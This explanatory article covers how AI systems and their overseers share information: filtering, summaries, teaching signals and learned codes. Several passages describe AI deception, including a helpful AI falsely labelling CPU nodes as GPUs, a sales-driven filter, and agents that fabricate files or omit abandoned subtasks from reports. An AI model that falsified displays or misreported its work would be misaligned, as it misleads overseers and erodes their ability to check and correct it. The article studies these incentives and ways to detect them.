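| What the overseer believes about the AI | Her probability that the missing version is available |
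|---|---|
| It never removes anything | 0 |
| It is equally likely to filter the list or leave it alone | 1/5 |
| It always removes incompatible versions | 1/3 |

The last figure is correct if the AI filters the list, because a version is missing in three of the four equally likely cases and available in one of those three. Emmons and colleagues prove that an overseer who knows the AI's policy and the rules of the game can always form calibrated beliefs, meaning that things she gives a one-third chance happen a third of the time. If the policy changes between rounds, she also needs to know how it started and how it is updated. Instead of knowing the policy, she can use probabilities over the possible policies, as in the middle row, if those probabilities are calibrated. The researchers use the term "interference" instead of "deception" because the AI can leave her less certain without leading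 her to believe anything false.

Few users know an AI's policy this well. In the example, an overseer who thinks the list is complete still picks a working version, because choosing a version is her only decision. She could make a mistake if she used the list for another purpose. For example, she might have been willing to upgrade her other software to run the newest CUDA, but she would drop the idea if the list led her to think that version was unavailable.

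### If the AI can simply tell her

The AI in the package example could leave the list alone if it could write "versions 3 and 7 are compatible" underneath. By another theorem, if the AI has a free channel with enough possible messages to report everything it observes, there is some team optimum in which no single action interferes with what the overseer sees. The overseer can also take what she sees at face value. Once the AI has reported its observations, she can work out what it would have hidden, so the argument from the logging example applies.

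Emmons and colleagues doubt that this settles the matter in practice. Reading takes time and effort, and they expect that people and AI systems will sometimes fail to understand each other. In the package example, if reading the note lowers the reward by c, the full list with a note yields 1 − c and the filtered list yields 1, so the AI again does better by filtering, however small c is.

An AI also has to leave out nearly all of what it reads when there is too much for any user to read. The original ChatGPT could process 4,096 tokens, or word fragments, at a time. When Emmons and colleagues published their paper in 2025, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could process 2 million, which they compare to 16 novels. Assistants that search the web already return a summary of what they find.

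### A long manual and a short summary

The AI may also have a reason to withhold details that it knows no better than the overseer would. In this example, the overseer wants to run a command with one of two flags (settings). The worse flag is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7. Either flag could be the better one, and all four combinations are equally likely. The AI can show her the full manual, which lists the exact values, or a summary, which identifies the better flag but not how much better it is.

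A perfectly rational overseer would choose the better flag either way and get an average of 4. This overseer makes mistakes, more often when the options are close. Her choices follow the same formula as the overseer's comparisons in reinforcement learning from human feedback. The results below are for β = 1, where β measures how consistently she chooses.

| | Difference she sees | How often she picks the worse flag | Average payoff |
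|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, better flag worth 7 | 7 | 0.1% | 6.99 |
| Manual, better flag worth 1 | 1 | 26.9% | 0.73 |
| Summary | 4 | 1.8% | 3.93 |

The two manual rows are equally likely, so the manual yields about 3.86 on average. The summary yields about 3.93, so the AI does slightly better by withholding the exact values. Both the AI's action and its policy count as interference. This doesn't contradict the earlier theorems, which assume that the overseer makes the best use of what she sees.

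The overseer makes more mistakes with the manual only because she learns from it that the choice sometimes hardly matters, and mistakes lose the least in those cases. Emmons and colleagues explain the result partly by saying that a long manual is easier to misread, but the manual's length is not part of the calculation. A person who took less care over small decisions would behave the same way, and she might not want the AI to make a small decision look larger.

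The result also depends on how error-prone she is:

| β | Summary | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.39 | 2.60 |
| 0.5 | 3.52 | 3.71 |
| 1 | 3.93 | 3.86 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 3.94 |

The manual is better when β is below about 0.77. An overseer who chooses almost at random benefits from seeing the 7, because only a large difference affects her choice much. A fairly reliable overseer makes nearly all her mistakes on close calls, and the summary removes those. Emmons and colleagues show that this pattern holds whenever the extra detail never changes which option is best. If the detail can change which option is best, a sufficiently reliable overseer is better off seeing it.

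*Less Rational, More Transparent* (Feng, Ho and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model of error and also constructs a case in which a user strictly prefers the less informative message. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) considers someone who follows a fixed rule that may not be the best one, and shows that more data can hurt her if and only if her expected loss isn't a concave function of the probabilities that the data support. Concavity means that replacing one vague conclusion with several sharper ones never raises the loss on average. Uncertainty about which rule the reader will follow can sometimes restore the guarantee that more data won't hurt, so an AI that writes for many kinds of reader may have less reason to withhold information than one that can predict a particular reader's mistakes.

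Limited attention can be another reason to leave things out. In *Attention Management* (2020), Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei study a well-meaning sender whose reader finds it an effort to process information. Full information is always best if there is only one issue, but with several, leaving some information out can lead the reader to pay attention to the rest. Their follow-up, *Optimal Attention Management* (2020), describes a teacher preparing a student for an exam in which each answer is true, false or uncertain. If paying attention takes the student fairly little effort, the teacher does best to present some true or false answers as uncertain.

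The teacher, however, cares only about the student's score, not the effort of studying, so their objectives differ slightly. If the teacher gave effort the same weight as the student does, withholding would have no benefit, because the student would already choose what to study to maximise the same total, and having more to choose from couldn't lower it. An AI that withholds information to direct its overseer's attention may therefore be pursuing only part of her reward. UCLA Economics' *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience* describes a similar model, in which a sender who agrees with the reader about the right action gives a plain recommendation in clear-cut cases and full information in the others.

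### Choosing among five products

In the package example, filtering destroyed nothing the overseer needed. Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game in which filtering always destroys useful information. The game has five products, each with two attributes drawn at random between 0 and 1, and a product's value is the sum of its attributes. The overseer sees the first attribute of every product unless the AI hides that product from her. The AI sees the second attribute of some products. The overseer then chooses among the visible products by the first attribute alone, with errors that follow the same formula as before.

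In each setting, the AI hides a fixed number of products, from zero to four. It does best by hiding those with the lowest second attribute, counting unseen values as 0.5. Each setting ran for 30,000 trials.

The researchers first let the AI see two of the second attributes and varied β from 0.01 to 100. When the overseer chose almost at random, the AI did best by hiding four products, which effectively made the choice for her. As she became more reliable, hiding many products wasted more of her knowledge, so the AI did best by hiding fewer. The researchers then varied how many second attributes the AI could see. When it saw none, each hidden product lowered the reward. As it saw more, it did best by hiding more products, up to a point.

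The extreme cases are simple enough to calculate exactly. In this table, a reliable overseer always picks the visible product with the highest first attribute.

| Products hidden | Random overseer, AI sees 2 | Reliable overseer, AI sees 0 | Reliable overseer, AI sees 2 | Reliable overseer, AI sees 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.30 | 1.35 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.42 |
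| 3 | 1.13 | 1.17 | 1.29 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.33 |

When the overseer is reliable and there are two attributes, the AI gains only 0.02 by hiding one product and loses 0.12 by hiding four. Even an AI that sees the second attribute fully can't raise the average above 1.42 by hiding a fixed number of products. The average would be 1.48 if the AI could tell the overseer what it sees and she added the two attributes together.

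The overseer in the simulation never asks why a product is missing, and the AI hides the same number of products whether or not any of them is bad. Emmons and colleagues haven't tested their results on people, and they note that the trends may not carry over to other games. They also identify an incentive to interfere in order to learn the overseer's preferences from her responses.

### Telling helpful filtering from harmful filtering

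An AI with a different objective could produce the same list. Suppose it aims to get users to install the one version of CUDA that its developer sells support for, so it removes the other versions. When only the supported version is compatible, an AI that shares the overseer's reward would remove the same ones. In a summary for general readers, Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that a misaligned assistant might interfere to deceive, and conclude that interference isn't always bad.

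They suggest that future systems could tell users when they are interfering and let users override the interference. The package list could include a line reading "six incompatible versions hidden", with a button to show them. This would preserve nearly all the benefit of the filter, since the line takes only a moment to read, and an overseer who wanted to upgrade her other software could find the newest version. The line could be false, but she could use the button to check.

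An override that reveals hidden information helps only if it is practical to use. Early in 2026, Anthropic changed its coding agent, Claude Code, to display lines such as "Read 3 files" instead of file names. According to The Register's *Anthropic tries to hide Claude's AI actions. Devs hate it*, developers objected that they needed the names for security checks and to catch wrong actions early. A verbose mode restored the names but added so much other output that many found it impractical. The company made this choice, not the AI, but an AI that filtered its own reports would face the same difficulty. There can also be more than one reason to hide something. A member of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, explained that the interface hides the model's thinking by default because most people don't look at it, and that hiding it also reduces delay.

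Whether an overseer should insist on seeing everything depends on how much the filter helps her. In the flag example, the summary gives her an average payoff only 0.07 higher than the manual does. If an AI with other goals named the worse flag and she believed it, her average payoff would fall from 3.93 to 0.07. She should therefore insist on the manual if the chance of a false summary is above about 1.7 per cent, assuming that the AI can't alter the manual. In the package example, the filter raises her payoff from 0.53 to 1. Even if a hostile filter would leave only versions that fail, she should accept the filtered list unless the chance of a hostile filter is above 47 per cent.

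Spot checks can lower that uncertainty. Suppose a helpful AI makes occasional mistakes, so that 5 per cent of the versions it hides would have worked, while half of those the sales-driven AI hides would have worked. If the overseer tries one hidden version and it works, the odds that the AI is sales-driven rise tenfold. If she tries five and none works, those odds fall about 25-fold. The checks lose their value if the AI can predict which versions she will try.

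She could also check whether the filtering changes once someone gives her the compatibility table. An AI that shares her reward then no longer needs to filter the list, while the sales-driven AI has the same motive as before. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the theorem proves only that the helpful AI can stop filtering without loss, so it might continue anyway.

Openness by itself doesn't show that an AI shares the overseer's reward. Feng and colleagues study a platform that profits when users accept an offer, and that hides differences in quality by giving different products the same badge. A badge that barely persuades a perfectly rational user persuades an error-prone one only about half the time, so the platform does better with error-prone users if it reserves the badge for better products. Self-interest alone therefore leads it to reveal at least as much to less rational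 users as to more rational ones. The AI with the manual and the summary sometimes has reason to reveal less to a less rational user, even though it fully shares that user's interests.

An AI's reports of its own failures are more revealing. The AI in the logging example exposed its failures because the overseer needed to know about them before deciding what to do next, but current agents often don't. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 language models on 200 tasks with obstacles such as broken tools. The agents typically hid the problem by guessing results, switching to other sources or fabricating files, and instructions in the prompt reduced this only slightly. It is hard to see how a fabricated file helps the user. *DecepEval* (2026) also tests for hidden failures, including early mistakes that an agent conceals during a long task.

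Omissions are harder to spot than fabrications. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a task in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 was supposed to add and remove items in a Spotify account. It made the additions but abandoned the removals after a notice threatened its future eligibility. It then marked the task complete and reported only the additions, which were real. An evaluator could detect the omission only by comparing the original request, the notice and the final report. A user who read only the report would have to remember what she had asked for to notice the omission, and she still wouldn't learn why the agent had stopped.

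## How should information be arranged so that the AI learns what the overseer wants?

An overseer who does her own work well can leave the AI poorly informed, even if she hides nothing, because the action that earns the most reward now is often not the one that gives the AI the best evidence of what she values. A designer can ease this conflict by choosing which options she has, what she and the AI see, and how they can communicate.

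### Why an expert can be a poor teacher

In the game with paperclips and staples, an overseer who slightly prefers staples does better to make one of each, and so does one who slightly prefers paperclips, with a weight θ of 0.53.

| She makes | Worth now | The AI replies with | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two paperclips | 1.06 | 90 paperclips, worth 47.7 | 48.76 |
| One of each | 1 | 50 of each, worth 50 | 51 |

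Making two paperclips gives a total of 92θ, and making one of each gives 51 whatever θ is, so she should make two paperclips only when θ is above 51/92, or about 0.554. By the same reasoning, she should make two staples only when θ is below 41/92, or about 0.446. Between these values she should make one of each, whereas an expert who considered only her own two items would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

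Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this game to prove that acting as an expert isn't always the best response, even to an AI that expects an expert. Such an AI takes a mixed pair to mean that θ is exactly 0.5, so it makes 50 of each. When θ is 0.53, the AI's estimate is slightly wrong, but 50 of each is still what she wants.

Teaching has only a small benefit here. If every θ is equally likely, only about 11 per cent of overseers have a reason to depart from expert behaviour, and the average total rises from 69 to about 69.3. Most overseers have a clear enough preference that the expert's choice already leads the AI to the right reply. Teaching matters when an overseer's preference is close to a point where the AI's best reply changes, and when that reply has a large effect on the total.

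The researchers also simulated a harder teaching problem, in which an overseer steers a robot around a grid and the robot then acts alone from a random starting point. An overseer who demonstrates expert behavior goes straight to the most rewarding place and stays there, so the robot learns little except where that place is. An overseer who chooses her route to teach also visits other good areas. In tests on 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot lost less reward after the teaching route. The overseer was a program that knew how the robot learned, so the result shows what good teaching can achieve but not whether people teach this way.

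How much the robot learned also depended on how consistently it expected the overseer to act. If it expected random behaviour, it learned nothing from her route. If it expected perfect behaviour, many different reward functions predicted the same route, so she could not show which was hers. It did best when it expected her to be fairly consistent but not perfect.

### When the two misread each other

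Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to teach the system what they want, even if it assumes that they are just doing the task. But some users will just do the task, and the AI may not know which kind of user it has. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) call a person literal if she pursues her objective directly and pedagogic if she chooses actions that teach it. A literal robot assumes that the person is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes that she is pedagogic. Milli and Dragan asked which robot does more harm when its assumption is wrong.

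In one example, a robot tries to learn whether it may cross the grass by watching which route a person takes. It already knows that the pavement is allowed. If the grass is allowed too, a literal person is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If the grass is forbidden, both take the pavement.

Suppose the robot initially assigns equal probability to the grass being allowed or forbidden, then sees her take the pavement. A literal robot raises the probability that the grass is forbidden to two-thirds. A pedagogic robot becomes certain of it, because it assumes she is teaching and would have walked on the grass if she could. If she is literal, this certainty is unjustified, and further evidence can't easily correct it. A literal robot watching a teacher learns less from her than it could.

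Milli and Dragan prove that, for any shared reward, a literal robot with a pedagogic person does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal person. The proof has two steps:

1. The pedagogic person chooses her behaviour to suit a literal robot, so that pair does at least as well as a literal robot with a literal person.
2. The literal robot is the best partner for a literal person, so replacing it with a pedagogic robot can't help her.

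A pedagogic robot paired with a pedagogic person does better than any other pairing, so the theorem is a reason to choose a literal robot only when the designer is unsure how people will behave.

They then tested the four pairings on data from an earlier experiment with 60 participants. Each participant moved through a grid with three colours of tile. Each colour was either safe or lost points, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. Others knew that a learner would watch them and that they would also receive the learner's points as a bonus. This second group often visited several safe colours or looped over the same tiles to show the learner which colours were safe.

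As the theorem predicts, the literal robot did better with people who were teaching than the pedagogic robot did with people who were just doing the task. Surprisingly, it also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot with people who were teaching, though this difference was not statistically significant. In simulations where the teachers followed the researchers' model exactly, the pedagogic robot did better than the literal one.

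One reason is that people who try to teach do it in different ways. The pedagogic model described only 70 per cent of the participants who were teaching better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points, to 90 per cent, and the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pedagogic robot would still have been more accurate than the literal one, so real teachers must also differ from the model in ways the researchers didn't identify.

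Giving the pedagogic robot a model that predicted people's moves better didn't help. Milli and Dragan prove that such a model can make a robot worse at working out what people want. In their proof, the robot has records of three actions by one type of person and six by a second type. A third of each type's actions are ambiguous, meaning that either type might take them. With an accurate model of these frequencies, the robot considers the two types equally likely after an ambiguous action. With a less accurate model, in which the second type acts ambiguously two-thirds of the time, the robot favours the second type by two to one, which matches the records. However, this example works only because the robot starts by assuming that the two types are equally common. If it knew that the second type was twice as common in the records, the accurate model would give the same two-to-one odds.

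### A signal that loses no reward

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) defend what they call a pragmatic robot, one that treats the overseer's actions as deliberate signals. They describe a class of games in which an overseer can signal her goal without giving up any reward, and a method for finding those signals.

In one example, an overseer and a robot have stacked two blocks, and each will add one more, with the overseer going first. She wants either a wide shape, which needs both remaining blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block adds 1 to the shared reward, and each wrong block subtracts 1.

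Suppose the robot initially gives the wide shape a probability of 20 per cent. An overseer who wants the wide shape has to put her block at the side. One who wants the tall shape can start in either place, so a literal robot expects her to choose the side half the time. If she starts at the side, the robot therefore raises the probability of the wide shape only to one-third and puts its block on top. If she starts on top, the robot becomes certain that she wants the tall shape and puts its block at the side.

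The result is the tall shape either way, so the overseer cannot get the wide one. This happens whenever the robot initially gives the wide shape a probability below one-third. It doesn't help if the robot assumes she is perfectly rational, since a perfectly rational person who wants the tall shape could still start at the side.

The proposed method, pragmatic-pedagogic best response, avoids this by working through four levels of reasoning:

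1. An overseer acts as if she were alone.
2. A literal robot learns from her action and replies, with occasional errors.
3. An overseer chooses her action with that robot's likely reply in mind.
4. A robot interprets her action as the choice of the third-level overseer.

The third level breaks the tie. A block on top makes the literal robot certain of the tall shape, so it is less likely to make an error than after a block at the side. With a 20 per cent prior and β = 1 for the robot's errors, an overseer who wants the tall shape expects 1.76 from starting on top and 1.32 from starting at the side. One who wants the wide shape expects −0.24 from the top and 0.68 from the side. The best first move now depends on which shape the overseer wants, so if she chooses rationally, the fourth-level robot can be certain of her goal as soon as she places her block.

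Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that these four levels are enough to reach a team optimum if every goal has its own first move and none of those moves lowers the reward the two parties can still achieve. Their algorithm checks whether a game meets these conditions, in time proportional to the number of goals multiplied by the number of actions each party has. The game with paperclips and staples doesn't meet them, because the overseer gives up some reward by making a mixed pair, and she has only three moves for infinitely many values of θ.

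This table gives the average reward for each pairing when 20 per cent of overseers want the wide shape and nobody makes errors. It shows what the pragmatic robot gains and risks.

| | Overseers just do the task | Overseers signal their goal |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Pragmatic robot | 1.2 | 2 |

The pragmatic robot does badly in the first column because half the overseers who want the tall shape happen to start at the side, and the robot takes this as a request for the wide shape. The averages are in the order that Milli and Dragan's theorem requires. The pragmatic robot would have the higher average only if fewer than a quarter of the overseers who want the tall shape started at the side.

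But the average reward doesn't show how reward is distributed across overseers. The literal robot never builds the wide shape, so a fifth of overseers can't get what they want, however they behave. With the pragmatic robot, every overseer can get the shape she wants if she knows which move to make. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac therefore reply to Milli and Dragan that a pragmatic robot gives people more control over the result, even if it is sometimes wrong about how they behave.

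That is a good argument when someone can tell the overseer what each move means. It is weaker if she has to work out the four levels herself, because the signal depends on the literal robot in her reasoning sometimes making errors. If it never did, the tall shape would be equally safe from either starting move, and the tie would return. As its errors become rarer, the advantage of starting on top shrinks exponentially, so the pragmatic robot can rely on the signal only if she responds to ever smaller differences. The researchers calculated all their results for these two shapes and didn't test the method on people.

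### What a choice can't reveal

The overseer could signal the wide shape only because she had two places to put her block. If an overseer's options don't differ in some respect, the AI can't learn from her choice what she prefers in that respect. Emmons and colleagues show that this gives even a helpful AI a reason to misrepresent the options.

In their example, an overseer wants to run a job on a computing cluster and chooses between two of its machines, called nodes. Each node uses either graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), made by either Intel or AMD. She cares a great deal about the processor type and a little about the manufacturer, but the AI doesn't know which type or manufacturer she prefers. Later, the AI will have to choose between a GPU node and a CPU node for her.

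Both nodes available today have CPUs, one from Intel and one from AMD. Her choice is worth 1 if she picks the brand she prefers and 0 otherwise. The AI's later choice is worth 10 if it picks the kind of node she prefers and 0 otherwise. If she picks her favourite brand today, the AI learns nothing about GPUs and has to guess later. With all her possible preferences equally likely, the two choices together are worth 1 + 5 = 6 on average.

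The AI could instead alter the display to show GPUs on one of the CPU nodes. Her choice would then reveal which kind she prefers, and the later choice would be worth 10. She would get her preferred brand today only half the time, so the average total would be 10.5. An AI that shares her reward therefore has a reason to show her false information. Unlike the AI that removed incompatible packages from a list, this one also interferes at the level of its whole policy, because knowing the policy doesn't help her see which nodes are really available.

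She could make the false display unnecessary by using her choice as a code, for example by picking the first node if she prefers GPUs and the second if she prefers CPUs. This code is also worth 10.5 on average. But Emmons and colleagues consider it implausible that someone would ignore the nodes in front of her to send a message about different ones, unless she and the AI had already agreed on the code.

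If she can tell the AI that she prefers GPUs, she can also pick the brand she likes, and the total is 11. A channel from the AI to her is not enough, because the AI needs information that she has. Emmons and colleagues prove that if each party can tell the other everything it observes without reducing the reward, at least one optimal pair of policies involves no interference. Under those policies, the overseer can take what she sees at face value and choose what she likes best. The AI has no reason to distort the display, because it can inform her by message and learn about her from the messages she sends.

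Such a channel also removes the loss from teaching in the game with paperclips and staples. When θ is 0.53, the overseer could make two paperclips and tell the AI to make 50 of each, for a total of 51.06 instead of 51.

These gains depend on how much effort a question takes. In the cluster example, if a question lowered the reward by more than 0.5, the AI would do better to alter the display than to ask. Emmons and colleagues point out that asking before every decision would be cumbersome when an AI makes many of them. But the overseer's preference for GPUs probably lasts longer than one job. If one answer served for twenty later choices, the AI would have to interrupt her only once.

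### Choosing what to tell and what to ask

Economists use the term "information design" for the choice of who observes what. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow studied a sender who commits to a rule for what a receiver will learn. The receiver understands the rule and then does what is best for herself. Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris developed a more general theory, in which a designer chooses what several players in a game observe.

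In these models, the sender usually has a reason to withhold information only because it and the receiver want different things. If they share a reward and can communicate and process everything without effort, full disclosure is best, since either can ignore anything useless. But an AI and its overseer rarely have unlimited time or attention, so someone has to choose what information to share.

Information should be selected according to which decisions it could change. Suppose the AI in the cluster example must choose both the kind of node and the brand of processor for the overseer, and it can ask only one question. If it has no idea of either preference, asking about GPUs raises the expected reward from 5 to 10, while asking about the brand raises it from 0.5 to 1. The AI should ask about GPUs, although it is equally uncertain about both. If it were already 95 per cent sure that she preferred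 GPUs, asking about them would raise the expected reward by only 0.5, the same as asking about the brand.

A message also needs no more detail than the decision requires. The AI that makes paperclips and staples has only three possible replies, so the overseer needs only three messages to get the best one, even though θ can take infinitely many values.

### Learning a shared code by using it

Sometimes the overseer and the AI have no separate channel for communicating and no agreed code, so they must develop a code while they work. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study this in their repeated game, where the assistant sees the reward after each round.

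The assistant's rule assigns one reply to each action the overseer can take, so in each round she takes the action whose reply best suits her preference. If she has two actions and three possible preferences, each needing a different reply, the pair has to leave one preference unmet. They need to choose the replies that do the most good across all the preferences she will have.

Checking every pair of rules is impractical, since ten possible preferences and five actions for each party already give about 30 billion pairs. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues avoid this search by using submodularity, or diminishing returns, which here means that another good reply adds less when the existing buttons already serve her well. The guarantee of 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, comes from efficient methods for submodular problems.

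The researchers measure how far the pair falls short of that guarantee after T rounds:

shortfall = (1 − 1/e) × (reward from the best fixed pair of rules) − (reward the pair earned).

Without an agreed code, the total shortfall over T rounds grows at most in proportion to T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. The upper limit on the average shortfall per round therefore shrinks like 1/T^(1/4), and making it ten times smaller takes about 10,000 times as many rounds. If the human and the assistant agree on a code beforehand, the limit on the total grows only like T^(1/2), and the same reduction takes about 100 times as many rounds. No algorithm can improve on T^(1/2) by more than logarithmic factors. Whether a pair without an agreed code can match that rate is an open question.

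The human's algorithm plans both parties' rules and rarely changes the plan. The assistant keeps a separate record for each of her actions and favours the replies that have recently earned the most after that action. It doesn't need to know her preferences or how the reward depends on them. Each time she changes her plan, the assistant has to find the new replies by trial and error, unless she uses the agreed code to spell out the new rule in a short sequence of actions.

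The limit of 63 per cent comes from the difficulty of finding the best set of replies, not from misunderstanding or private information, since it would remain even if one planner chose both rules. An efficient algorithm with a better guarantee would imply that RP = NP, which means that computers could use random choices to quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can check quickly. The limit applies to the hardest games, and a pair may do much better in an ordinary one.

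The guarantee also depends on the human following her half of the algorithm, which is demanding. A real overseer won't plan billions of possible rules or keep to a convention just because a theorem assumes she will. Her preferences may also change in response to what the assistant does, whereas the main results assume that the sequence of preferences is fixed in advance.

*AssistanceZero* trains an assistant to work with a simulated person who imitates recorded human play. In a Minecraft building game, the assistant helps build a structure without knowing what it should look like when finished. There are about 10^400 possible goals, compared with eight in the experiment with coloured tiles and two in the block-building example. On structures that hadn't appeared in training, the new method produced more effective assistants than a carefully tuned version of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning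 algorithm.

This is good evidence that an assistant can handle a very large range of goals. However, the simulated person didn't adapt to the assistant, so the comparison can't show whether a person and an assistant would develop a useful code together.

### Three rules for designers

A designer should record what the overseer saw along with what she chose. Suppose the altered display shows a GPU node and a CPU node, and she picks the one labelled GPU, which is really the Intel machine. If the log contains only the real nodes, a system that later learns from it will infer that she prefers Intel. The log should also include the other options on her screen, because if she was choosing between Intel and AMD, her choice is no evidence about GPUs. The work of Lang and colleagues on partly informed evaluators supports this, since a designer must know what an overseer observed to correct for her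 mistaken beliefs.

Both sides should know in advance what questions and signals mean. With an agreed code, a tenfold improvement in the repeated game takes about 100 times as many rounds, rather than about 10,000 times as many. In the block-building example, one sentence of instruction would let every overseer get the shape she wants. The warehouse operator would likewise need to know that her robot asks only about hazards. If the designer can't be sure that people know the code, Milli and Dragan's results favour an AI that takes people's actions literally.

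Finally, the AI should ask about preferences separately from the choices they concern. The overseer can then choose what she wants now without worrying about what the AI will infer, and the AI has no reason to rearrange her options as a test. For the cluster, the AI could ask her once, before she sees the list, whether she generally prefers GPU or CPU nodes.
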